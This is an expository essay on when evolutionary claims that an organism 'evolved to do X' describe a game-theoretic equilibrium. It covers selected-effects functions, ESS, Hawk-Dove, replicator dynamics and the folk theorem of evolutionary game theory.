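# When does "an organism evolved to do X" describe a game-theoretic equilibrium?

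## What does "it evolved to do X" claim, and what is an equilibrium?

Biologists often explain a trait by naming what it does, as when they say that cats have claws to catch mice or that cacti have spines to keep herbivores away. Philosophers call such explanations teleological. Since the 1970s biologists have also described many of these traits using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's success depends on what the others do. They describe such a trait as part of an equilibrium, a state of the population in which no individual would do better with any other trait available to it. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because evolution changes populations generation by generation and does not always bring them to an equilibrium.

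### How an effect can explain its cause

A kitten has claws before it has caught a mouse, so catching mice cannot have produced them, yet people commonly explain the claws by saying they are for catching mice. Artefacts don't raise this problem, because the designer's intention comes before the object. *Teleological Explanation* (Birch, 2009) gives the example of a kettle, which has a heating element for boiling water because a designer wanted it to boil water. Nobody designed cats, so explaining their claws by purpose seems to require either a future event that acts on the past or a mind where there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr listed both among the reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology.

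Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks the worry about backwards causation rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens can't be what gives the knife that function. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why claws are for catching mice and not for shredding sofas.

The most widely held answer is the selected-effects theory, which Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, describes as the orthodoxy in the philosophy of biology. It goes back to an observation the philosopher Larry Wright made in 1973. Suppose some ancestors of today's cats had claws that gripped prey better than others did, and kittens tended to inherit their parents' kind of claw. The cats with the better grip caught more prey and raised more young, so their kind of claw became common. Today's claws then exist partly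 because earlier claws of the same kind caught prey. The ancestors' success in catching prey helps explain their descendants' claws, so every cause comes before its effect and the process requires no foresight.

Wright turned the idea into a general formula: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Critics found counterexamples to this broad formula, and later philosophers tied function more closely to copying and selection. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines an effect as a thing's "proper function" if, roughly, the thing is a copy of earlier things that had that effect and exists because they had it. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defines a trait's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Both definitions distinguish a function from a side effect. An insect's courtship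 display attracts both mates and predators, but only attracting mates helps to explain why insects still perform it.

Millikan's main argument for putting history into the definition is that a thing can have a purpose it cannot fulfill. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still what it is for, and a definition that mentions only what the heart can do now has trouble accounting for that. She accepts that if a freak collision of molecules produced an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but have no function, because the double would have no ancestors. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, because it has the marks by which people recognize a purpose but lacks the history that purposes depend on.

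Under the selected-effects theory, a trait has a function only if several things are true of its history. Birch quotes a list of these requirements from the philosopher Robert Brandon, whose example is a flower that is red to attract pollinators. The lineage must once have included flowers of other colours, and the differences must have been heritable. Pollinators must have discriminated by colour itself rather than by something correlated with it, and this discrimination must have led to today's red flowers. Biologists rarely have evidence for all of this when they assign a function to a trait. Birch notes that they assign functions anyway, often based on what a trait does now. So they may not always use "function" in the selected-effects sense.

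Another difficulty, raised by the philosopher Robert Cummins, is that complex organs evolve through a long series of small changes. Nobody believes that a winged sparrow was once born into a population of wingless sparrows and that its descendants took over, and presumably no clawed cat ever displaced a population of clawless ones. If so, selection never favoured wings over no wings, or claws over no claws. Birch considers a reply that makes a narrower claim, that selection among claw shapes can explain why cats' claws are sharp rather than blunt, even if it cannot explain why cats have claws at all.

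Birch prefers to explain the whole organ by its place on a "fitness landscape", a map that assigns a level of reproductive success to each possible trait. He reasons that many small steps uphill tend to end at the same peak from many starting points. This explanation requires the landscape to stay reasonably constant, which it doesn't when an animal's success depends on what the other animals are like.

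### What "it evolved to do X" may assert

One sentence about cats and mice can thus carry several meanings, which differ in what would make them false.

Under the selected-effects theory, the sentence means that past selection favoured claws because they caught mice. This is the history claim, and it can be true whatever claws do for a cat now. Catching mice is then the selected-effect function of the claws.

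A biologist may instead be making a best-response claim, which is that no available alternative would give a cat higher fitness than the claws it has, given what the rest of the population does. Fitness means an individual's expected reproductive success, most simply the number of surviving offspring it can expect. The available alternatives are only the variants that heredity can supply, such as longer or blunter claws, and not everything an engineer might think of. Okasha defends this as the right way to understand adaptation whenever organisms affect one another's success. He argues that an individual's fitness always depends on its environment as well as its own traits, and that the traits of other individuals are a legitimate part of that environment.

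The goal claim is that organisms, treated as something like agents, behave as if they were maximizing some quantity by doing X. For example, a cat hunts as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, with its claws among the means. How literally to take this language is disputed. Mayr asked why a warbler at his house in New Hampshire set off south on the night of August 25th. As Woodford (2016) reads him in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, Mayr answered that the warbler's ancestors had done the same and reproduced successfully, and that nobody needs to credit the bird with a goal. Woodford suspects that most philosophers of biology regard purposes as a useful fiction, while some biologists, including Alan Grafen, hold that fitness really is the goal for which selection designs organisms. The "as if" wording is compatible with both views. The goal claim is still stronger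 than the best-response claim, because a single trait may be the best available even if the animal's behaviour as a whole maximizes nothing.

The history claim can hold where the best-response claim fails. Humans crave sugar. While sweet food was scarce, the craving led people to ripe fruit and the energy in it, and that is plausibly why selection favoured it. In a town full of cheap sweets the same craving leads people to eat more than is good for them. "Humans evolved a taste for sugar to find energy-rich food" is still true as history, although a person with a weaker craving might now do better. (Strictly, the best-response claim fails only if a weaker craving would mean more surviving children, and not merely better teeth.)

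A trait can also be the best one available for a purpose without having evolved for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on teleology describes how feathers may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, then kept their owners warm, and later served as control surfaces in flight. When feathers first helped an animal move through the air, they may well have been the best covering available for that purpose, even though past selection had not favoured them for it. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined the word "exaptation" for such changes of use.

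### Games without choosers

The words "given what the rest of the population does" make no difference when a trait is equally useful no matter who else has it. Thick fur, for example, keeps an animal warm however furry its neighbours are. But very often a trait's fitness depends on how common it and competing traits are, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

The classic example predates evolutionary game theory. In 1930, R. A. Fisher asked why many species produce about as many males as females even where most males never mate, as in the northern elephant seal. Every pup has one father and one mother, so if a population has twice as many females as males, the average male fathers twice as many pups as the average female bears. A parent that produces sons can then expect more grandchildren than a parent that produces daughters. If males are more numerous, the advantage shifts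 to parents that produce daughters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains, the advantage of the rarer sex pushes the population towards equal numbers.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) brought this way of reasoning into general use with *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. They asked why fights between animals of the same species rarely end in serious injury. Using game theory and computer simulations, they showed that restraint can benefit the individual animal that holds back, whereas the common explanation had been that it benefits the species.

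In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to them, and the payoff each player receives for each combination of strategies. When the players are people, the theory usually assumes that they reason about their options. Bacteria also release signals whose value depends on what other bacteria do, but they don't deliberate, as O'Connor notes in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*. Evolutionary game theory therefore doesn't assume reasoning. It defines a strategy as a trait or rule of behaviour that an organism inherits, and a payoff as a gain or loss in offspring. Organisms don't have to compare strategies, because those with higher payoffs leave more copies in the next generation.

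A strategy is a best response to a population if no other available strategy would have a higher payoff in that population. The population is at a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use is a best response to it. If π(y, x) is the payoff to an individual that plays y against one that plays x, then a population in which everybody plays x is at a Nash equilibrium when π(x, x) ≥ π(y, x) for every available strategy y. The equilibrium is strict if every alternative does worse, meaning that π(x, x) > π(y, x) for every available y other than x.

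A Nash equilibrium that is not strict can be fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on game theory illustrates this with two strategies, here called A and B. When two A-players meet, each earns 2, and in every other pairing each player earns 1. A population of B-players is at a Nash equilibrium because a lone A-player among them earns 1, the same as everyone else. Since A-players are at no disadvantage, they may persist or multiply by chance. Once they begin to meet one another, they earn 2 in those meetings, and A spreads through the population.

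To exclude such cases Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. The usual definition has two parts. Strategy x is an ESS if, for every other strategy y,

1. π(x, x) ≥ π(y, x), and
2. if π(x, x) = π(y, x), then π(x, y) > π(y, y).

Both conditions follow from comparing average payoffs. Suppose that mutants playing y make up a small share ε of a population of x-players, and that individuals meet at random. An x-player earns on average (1 − ε)π(x, x) + επ(x, y), and a mutant earns (1 − ε)π(y, x) + επ(y, y). When ε is tiny, nearly all meetings are with x-players, so the mutants fail if they do worse against x than the residents do. If both do equally well against x, the rare meetings with mutants determine which type earns more, so the residents must do strictly better in those meetings. Strategy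 B meets the first condition but not the second, because a B-player earns 1 against an A-player, while two A-players earn 2 from each other.

Every strict Nash equilibrium of this kind is an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium. In 1979 Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved that the two conditions hold exactly when there is some share of the population below which mutants do worse than the residents, whichever strategy they play, as long as the mutants all play the same strategy. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) uses a looser wording that can mislead. It describes an ESS as a strategy such that no mutant can do better when everyone adopts it. Taken literally, this is only the first condition, which strategy B would satisfy.

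### Hawks and Doves

The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource that is worth V to whichever gets it. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Two Doves share the resource, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. When two Hawks fight, each is equally likely to gain V or to lose C from injury. The game is interesting when C is greater than V. With V = 4 and C = 16, the payoffs are:

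| Payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| a Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −6 | V = 4 |
| a Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Each payoff is added to the number of offspring an animal would have had without the contest, so a negative payoff means the animal has fewer offspring than it otherwise would.

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk gets 4 while the Doves get 2, so Hawks increase. In a population of Hawks, a lone Dove gets 0 while the Hawks lose 6, so Doves increase. Neither uniform population is at a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a share p of the population are Hawks and pairs form at random. A Hawk can expect −6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 10p, and a Dove can expect 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p. These are equal when p = V/C = 1/4, where both types expect 1.5. An animal would then do equally well as either type, so each is playing a best response and the population is at a Nash equilibrium, though not a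 strict one.

Two players with distinct roles could reach another solution, in which one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. Neither would gain by switching, because the Hawk's payoff would drop from 4 to 2 and the Dove's from 0 to −6. Opponents that meet at random in a single population have no roles to determine which of them plays Hawk. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that in "symmetric" contests, where opponents do not differ in any relevant way, the ESS is likely to be a mixed strategy, which prescribes each action with a certain probability.

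In the Hawk-Dove game that probability is again a quarter. Suppose that animals inherit a probability of playing Hawk, and that all residents have the value 1/4. Hawk and Dove both earn 1.5 against these residents, so any mutant also earns 1.5 against them, whatever its own probability. The first ESS condition is therefore a tie, and the second determines whether a mutant can invade. If a mutant plays Hawk with probability q, a resident earns 8(1/4 − q)² more against it than another mutant of the same kind does. This difference is positive for every q other than 1/4, so no mutant can invade. Against a pure Hawk, for instance, a resident loses only 1.5 on average, while another pure Hawk loses 6.

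Suppose one population has one Hawk for every three Doves, and in another every animal plays Hawk a quarter of the time. Attacks are equally common in both, so an observer would have to follow individuals from one contest to the next to tell the populations apart. In the first population, the ratio of Hawks to Doves is stable, but neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS. In the second, the ESS is the mixed strategy that every animal plays.

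The difference also matters for the history claim. A mixer inherits a probability of attacking rather than the act itself. As Okasha points out, an animal that attacks today might conceivably descend from ancestors that all happened to play Dove. If a behaviour got its function only from what it did in the animal's own ancestors, this attack would have no function. Okasha proposes counting the behaviour's effects across the whole ancestral population.

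### From a balance to a process

The calculations so far compare payoffs at a single moment. Describing evolution also requires a population state, which is the share of the population that has each strategy (a quarter Hawks and three quarters Doves, say), and a rule for how that state changes over time. The standard rule is the replicator equation, in which the growth rate of a strategy's share is proportional to the strategy's fitness minus the population's mean fitness. A version for separate generations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on game theory also gives, multiplies each share by the strategy's fitness and divides by the mean.

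Suppose every animal would have 10 offspring without any contests, and the population starts with equal numbers of Hawks and Doves. The Hawks' payoff is −1 and the Doves' is 1, so their fitnesses are 9 and 11 and the mean is 10. The share of Hawks falls from 50 per cent to 45 per cent in one generation. If the population instead starts with 10 per cent Hawks, the fitnesses are 13 and 11.8, and the share of Hawks rises to about 10.9 per cent. In both cases, the share of Hawks moves towards 25 per cent.

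A state that does not change under the rule is a rest point. The state with a quarter of Hawks is one, and so is the state with no Hawks, because Doves that breed true produce only Doves. The two states respond differently to a small disturbance. If a few Hawks arrive among the Doves, their numbers grow and the population does not return to the all-Dove state. If a few extra Hawks join the population that already has a quarter of them, the proportion falls back to a quarter. A rest point to which the population returns after any small disturbance is asymptotically stable. It is the simplest kind of attractor, which is a set of states that the population approaches from all nearby states. An attractor may also be a cycle that the population keeps moving around, or something more complex. The starting states from which a population ends up at a given attractor form its basin of attraction.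 Under the replicator equation, the basin of the one-quarter state contains every mixture of Hawks and Doves.

In this game, then, selection leads to the equilibrium identified by comparing payoffs, but this result covers only one game with two strategies, under particular rules of inheritance and change. Best response, Nash equilibrium and ESS are defined only in terms of payoffs, and O'Connor stresses that one can identify an ESS without specifying any dynamics. Okasha adds that some games with frequency-dependent selection have no ESS, and that where one exists, the population may fail to reach it even if selection is the only force at work. Because equilibrium is a static concept, anyone who infers the best-response claim from the history claim has to prove that the evolutionary process leads to such a state, and specify the assumptions under which it does.

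## When does a population at rest sit at a Nash equilibrium?

John Nash introduced the equilibrium named after him in his 1950 Princeton doctoral thesis, and on its last pages he gave two interpretations of it. In one, rational players predict how other rational players will act. In the other, which Nash called the "mass-action" interpretation, nobody has to understand the game. Each position in the game has a large population of participants, who meet at random and learn from experience which strategies give higher payoffs. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that neither interpretation appears in any other publication by Nash, and evolutionary biologists later rediscovered the mass-action idea. In their version, reproduction replaces learning. To find out whether that process leads to a Nash equilibrium, one needs an equation for how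 the population state changes.

### From births to the replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation that others later named the replicator equation. They assumed haploid organisms, which carry a single copy of each gene, and supposed that each one keeps the same strategy for life and passes it on to all its offspring. Let nᵢ be the number of organisms with strategy i, and let their fitness fᵢ be the rate at which each of them adds to that number, counting births minus deaths. The number then grows at the rate fᵢ. The whole population N grows at the mean fitness f̄, which weights each strategy's fitness by its share. Since the share xᵢ is nᵢ divided by N, its growth rate is the growth rate of nᵢ minus that of N:

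dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Anything that adds equally to everybody's fitness cancels out of this equation. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, every animal had 10 offspring apart from its contests. Those offspring slow the change from one generation to the next, but they have no effect here. The equation also assumes that opponents meet at random and that the population is large enough for chance to average out.

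In that game, when a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's payoff exceeds a Dove's by (4 − 10p) − (2 − 2p) = 2 − 8p. The Hawks' advantage over the mean is (1 − p) times that, which gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 8p).

The right-hand side is positive when p is between 0 and 1/4 and negative when p is between 1/4 and 1. When half the population are Hawks, their share falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and when 10 per cent are Hawks, it rises at a rate of about 0.11. Close to 1/4, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 0.46 units of time, so the population keeps approaching the equilibrium but never reaches it.

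### The folk theorem

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists four results that connect the replicator equation with Nash equilibria, which specialists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. One of them requires only stability, which is a weaker condition than asymptotic stability. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, even if it never returns to the exact point.

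1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
3. If a population starts with all strategies present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use is a best response, so all of them have the same fitness, which is also the population's mean fitness. Their shares therefore don't change. A strategy that nobody uses stays at a share of zero, since only organisms that already have a strategy can pass it on.

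A stable rest point must be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a rest point isn't one. The strategies in use there have equal fitness, or their shares would be changing, so some strategy that nobody uses must do better. Call its advantage over the mean d. (For a Hawk among Doves, d is 2.) Fitness changes only gradually as the shares change, so in every state close enough to the rest point, this strategy still beats the mean by at least d/2. If a few individuals with that strategy arrive, however few, their share grows exponentially until the population has moved away from the rest point, so the rest point is not stable.

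A similar argument applies to a population that starts with all strategies present and converges. Suppose some strategy earns more than the mean payoff at the limit. Its share was positive at the start, and the replicator equation never reduces a positive share to zero in finite time, so the strategy is still present when the population nears the limit. Its share would then grow exponentially forever, which is impossible because no share can exceed one.

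In a strict Nash equilibrium everyone uses the same strategy, because two strategies in use would have equal fitness and neither would be the only best response. Every alternative is less fit by some margin, and in nearby states it is still less fit by at least half that margin. In those states the common strategy is therefore fitter than the population average whenever anyone uses another strategy, so its share rises towards one.

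With these results, a biologist can sometimes support the best-response claim by observing that a population persists. If a population state is stable even though mutation keeps introducing a few individuals with every available variant, no variant has a higher fitness there. But the theorem doesn't cover variants that never arise. It also doesn't guarantee that a population settles down, and in some games the population cycles instead. For organisms with separate generations, *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings* (2022) extends all four results to a wide class of discrete-time equations.

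### Why an ESS is asymptotically stable

In the Hawk-Dove game, the population returns to the one-quarter state because that state corresponds to an ESS. The folk theorem doesn't explain the return, since the state is not a strict equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is asymptotically stable under a mild extra condition, and Hofbauer and colleagues proved it without that condition in 1979.

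Let p be an ESS that prescribes strategy i with probability pᵢ, and consider a population of pure types, each of which always uses one strategy. The theorem is about the state in which the types' shares match those probabilities. For any other state x, define

D(x) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ),

where the sum includes only strategies that p uses. Information theorists call D the relative entropy. It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so it works as a kind of distance from the equilibrium. The replicator equation gives the growth rate of each xᵢ as fᵢ − f̄, and therefore

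dD/dt = −Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = −[π(p, x) − π(x, x)].

Here π(p, x) is the payoff an individual playing p would get in population x, and π(x, x) is the mean payoff in that population. The distance falls as long as an individual playing p would do better than average.

In every state x near an ESS p, π(p, x) is greater than the population's mean payoff. Such a state has the same overall mix of behaviour as a population of p-players joined by a small group of mutants who all play some strategy y. An ESS has a threshold share below which mutants do worse than residents, whichever strategy the mutants play. Below this threshold, π(p, x) is greater than π(y, x), and so also greater than the mean, which averages the two. D therefore falls along every nearby path until the population is back at p.

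In the Hawk-Dove game, when a share x of the population are Hawks, D falls at the rate 8(1/4 − x)², the same expression given earlier for the residents' advantage over a mutant in meetings with mutants. D is about 0.13 when half the population are Hawks and about 0.09 when 45 per cent are. If an ESS uses every strategy in the game, as this one does, p-players do better than average in every state other than the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the population then converges to the equilibrium from any start at which all strategies are present.

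Continuous time matters more here than for the folk theorem. Taylor and Jonker give a three-strategy game in which paths of the replicator equation spiral very slowly in towards an ESS. With separate generations, the population instead takes a straight step in the curve's current direction and lands slightly outside the curve. These errors accumulate and carry the population away from the ESS.

### Where the converses fail

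None of the four statements in the folk theorem holds in reverse. The simplest counterexample is a population of one type, such as all Doves. The replicator equation includes no mutation, so this population is always at rest, even if every alternative would do better.

Hofbauer and Sigmund remove these spurious rest points by adding immigrants of each of the n strategies at a small rate ε. By a standard fixed-point theorem, the modified equation has a rest point with all strategies present. At that point, no strategy beats the mean payoff by as much as nε. As ε shrinks to zero, the limit of such rest points is a state in which no strategy beats the mean, which is a Nash equilibrium. This also proves that every game of this kind has at least one Nash equilibrium.

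A Nash equilibrium need not be stable. In the earlier game with strategies A and B, where A-players gain only from meeting one another, all-B is a Nash equilibrium. But if a share a of the population plays A, that share grows at the rate a²(1 − a), so no population that contains any A-players converges to all-B. The growth is very slow at first. Strategy A takes about 51 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent of the population, and then only about 52 more to reach half. A biologist who watched only this early stage could easily think the population was at rest.

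Even asymptotic stability does not imply that a state is an ESS. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman supplied the best-known example, a game with these payoffs:

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy has a third of the population, all three earn 2/3, so the population is at a Nash equilibrium. To test its stability, one makes a linear approximation of the replicator equation near that point and computes the eigenvalues, which describe how small deviations grow, shrink or rotate. They are −1/3 ± i√2/3. *Evolutionary games on graphs* also notes that the real part is negative, which means small deviations die out. The imaginary part means the population spirals as it returns.

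Equal thirds nevertheless fails the second ESS condition. A mutant that always plays strategy 1 earns 2/3 against a resident that plays each strategy a third of the time, the same as another resident would. To be an ESS, the resident strategy would then have to earn more than the mutant against other such mutants, but it earns −4/3 and the mutant earns 0.

What happens next depends on what the organisms inherit. Suppose first that every organism is a pure type and that a few extra 1-players join the population. They have the highest fitness, and if the disturbance is small, their excess grows by about a third. Meanwhile, strategy 2 becomes rarer and strategy 3 slightly more common. Against a 3-player, a 1-player loses 4 and a 2-player gains 5. So strategy 1 then declines, strategy 2 recovers, and the population spirals in to equal thirds.

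Suppose instead that every resident inherits the mixed strategy. Until mutants arrive, this population behaves identically to the previous one. Against the residents, the mutant 1-players do as well as anyone, and against one another they do better than a resident would. They spread until the whole population plays strategy 1, which is a strict Nash equilibrium.

Taylor and Jonker found the same discrepancy in another game and traced it to differences within the invading group. Their invaders were of two types, in the ratio 18 to 17, and on average did better than the residents. But the second type did much better than the first, so the group could not keep its composition, and the population moved sideways and circled back to the equilibrium. The invaders could have exploited their advantage only by sharing their gains. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, Ross Cressman later showed that the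 ESS conditions hold exactly when the population's average strategy returns to the equilibrium whatever types the population contains, pure or mixed, as long as some combination of those types averages to the equilibrium strategy.

The table lists the concepts from most to least demanding, for one population under the replicator equation. A state that meets the definition in one row also meets the definitions in every row below it. The one new example is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a win adds as much to payoff as a loss subtracts. In that game, the population cycles around equal shares of the three strategies without getting closer to them.

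| Concept | Example that does not satisfy the row above |
|---|---|
| Strict Nash equilibrium | (none above) |
| ESS | A quarter Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game |
| Asymptotically stable rest point | Equal thirds in Zeeman's game |
| Stable rest point | Equal thirds in ordinary rock-paper-scissors |
| Nash equilibrium | All-B in the game with strategies A and B |
| Rest point | All Doves in the Hawk-Dove game |

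Huttegger and Zollman (2010) object to biologists' reliance on the second row, because an ESS analysis tests whether an equilibrium survives a few mutants and so gives only a partial account of the dynamics. Zeeman's game supports their objection. A search for ESSs finds the all-1 state but misses the other attractor, and it doesn't show which starting states lead to each. *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity* (Nassor, Biermé and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats these kinds of state separately. It generates systems at random and counts the states of each kind in each system, since some systems have several and others none.

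### When the opponents come from different populations

In the games so far, any two individuals could meet on equal terms. In many real contests the two have different roles, such as owner and intruder, male and female, or parent and offspring. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund consider such asymmetries much more pronounced in nature than in games people play for fun. A strategy for these contests can specify an action for each role, such as "attack if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder".

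Reinhard Selten proved that an ESS can't be a mixed strategy when opponents always have different roles (*A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, 1988). Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) prove the slightly stronger statement that every such ESS is a strict Nash equilibrium. Suppose that owners have an alternative action that does as well against resident intruders as their current one. A mutant that takes this alternative as an owner and behaves like a resident as an intruder does as well against residents as the residents do. To exclude it, residents would have to do better than mutants against mutants. But owners only meet intruders, and mutant intruders behave just like resident ones, so the alternative does equally well against them. Mutants and residents also do equally well as intruders, because they behave the same way in that role. Selection therefore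 doesn't remove the mutant, so the resident strategy isn't an ESS.

The replicator equation for two separate populations leads to the same conclusion. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that, once the speed of motion is suitably rescaled, the equation preserves the volume of any region of states in which all strategies are present. Such a region can change shape but can't shrink to a point, so no state with every strategy present attracts all nearby states. A rest point is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) gives the corresponding folk theorem for any number of populations.

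The Hawk-Dove game shows how much this changes. Let p be the share of Hawks among owners and q their share among intruders, and suppose that owners fight only intruders. Then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 8q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2 − 8p).

It is still a Nash equilibrium for a quarter of each population to be Hawks. But if slightly more than a quarter of owners are Hawks, intruders do better as Doves, and once fewer than a quarter of intruders are Hawks, owners do better as Hawks. If the share of Hawks among owners (p) starts above the share among intruders (q), and both strategies are present in each population, all owners end up as Hawks and all intruders as Doves. If q starts above p, the reverse happens. The mixture survives only if p and q are exactly equal. The best-response claim is true of an owner's aggression in the first outcome and of an owner's retreat in the second, even though the payoffs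 are the same in both.

Nash's mass-action interpretation assigned a separate population to each position in the game. Under the replicator equation, these populations can settle reliably only at strict equilibria. Mixed equilibria do not attract them, although Nash's existence theorem relies on mixed equilibria in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors.

### How much depends on the replicator equation

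The replicator equation describes organisms whose offspring inherit their parents' strategy. Other equations may fit better when animals or people change their behaviour by learning. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) groups these equations by how an individual revises its strategy.

Under imitative dynamics, individuals copy others' strategies. Suppose each individual occasionally observes a random member of the population and copies it only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The population then follows the replicator equation exactly. Other imitation rules change how fast strategies spread, but according to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the folk theorem still holds if strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates.

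Under best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population switches to the current best response at each moment. If half the population starts as Hawks, Dove is the best response, and the share of Hawks falls until it reaches one quarter after about 0.69 units of time. It then stays there, whereas under the replicator equation it would approach one quarter without reaching it. An all-Dove population is not at rest under best-response dynamics, because individuals can adopt Hawk without a Hawk to copy. The rule therefore describes animals that inherit their behaviour poorly, unless mutation supplies the missing strategy.

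Despite these differences, the local stability results largely carry over. Sandholm proved that a "regular" ESS, which satisfies the mild extra condition that Taylor and Jonker used, is asymptotically stable under best-response dynamics. In games with pairwise meetings, the extra condition is that every unused strategy does strictly worse than those in use. Sandholm proved the same result for broad families of rules in which individuals compare the payoff of a random alternative with their own payoff or with the population's average. Cressman had already proved it for imitative dynamics.

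For strict equilibria, an even weaker condition is enough. *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2012) requires only that, near the equilibrium, the correlation between growth rates and payoffs stays above some positive number whenever the population is changing. The population then stays near the equilibrium, and returns to it exactly if there is no other rest point nearby. The best strategy may still become less common for a while along the way.

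Convergence from distant starting states is harder to guarantee. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, identify a class of games in which many rules achieve it. They call a game stable if, for any two population states x and y,

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)) ≤ 0.

Roughly, when some individuals switch strategies, the payoff of their new strategy must not rise by more than the payoff of their old one. The Hawk-Dove game qualifies because raising the share of Hawks by 10 percentage points lowers a Hawk's payoff by 1 and a Dove's by only 0.2. Any game with random pairwise meetings and an ESS that uses every strategy also qualifies. Rock-paper-scissors qualifies if a win adds at least as much to a player's payoff as a loss subtracts. Another example is the war of attrition, in which two animals wait for a resource and the one that gives up first loses it.

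In a stable game, the population approaches the set of Nash equilibria from every starting state under best-response dynamics and under the standard versions of the two comparison rules. The results are somewhat weaker for the replicator equation, because a missing strategy stays missing and a population that plays ordinary rock-paper-scissors circles its equilibrium without approaching it. Hofbauer and Sandholm also construct a rule of change under which growth rates always correlate positively with payoffs, but the population fails to converge in some stable games. Stable games are a restricted class. Zeeman's game is not stable, because it has two separate attractors, and Sandholm observes that a typical game with many strategies meets none of the known conditions for convergence from every starting state.

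## Is an equilibrium also a local optimum?

At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use is optimal for the organism using it, given what the others do. Biologists also call a whole population optimal when its mean fitness is higher than in any similar population state. Every organism in a population can be playing a best response even though the population's mean fitness is lower than it was before selection began.

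### Climbing a fixed landscape

The two kinds of optimum go together when an organism's fitness doesn't depend on who else is in the population, as with thick and thin fur. Suppose type i always has fitness kᵢ. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two types' shares then grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness. With a difference of 0.1 per generation, the ratio doubles about every seven generations. The fittest type present therefore takes over from any starting mixture. As Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, show, mean fitness never falls on the way, because

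df̄/dt = Σ kᵢ dxᵢ/dt = Σ kᵢxᵢ(kᵢ − f̄) = Var(k).

Var(k) is the variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean. If half the population has fitness 11 and half has 12, the variance is 0.25, and mean fitness rises at 0.25 per unit of time. Mean fitness stops rising when only one type is left.

That type is the best of those present, but not necessarily the best imaginable. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured the problem as a fitness landscape, or adaptive landscape, on which selection pushes a population uphill. Suppose short claws give a fitness of 10, medium claws 8 and long claws 13, and that mutation changes claws only a little at a time. A population with short claws then keeps them, because every available mutant is slightly worse. It is at a local optimum, a peak separated from a higher one by a valley. Wright thought that small populations sometimes cross such valleys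 by chance. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, explains that Fisher accepted that chance fluctuations occur but denied that major adaptive change depends on them.

The claw landscape assigns a fitness to each trait, whereas Wright's usually assigns a mean fitness to each composition of the population. When fitness is frequency-dependent, the trait landscape changes shape as the population evolves. The landscape of mean fitness keeps its shape, but selection may push the population downhill on it. For this reason, Fisher complained that Wright's equation treated selection "as though it were governed by the average condition of the species".

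### What Fisher's theorem says

Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. For asexual types with constant fitness, this is the equation above. Fisher claimed that the theorem held far more generally, and for about forty years most readers understood him to mean that mean fitness never falls. They could find cases in which it does fall, so they concluded that the theorem needed many special assumptions.

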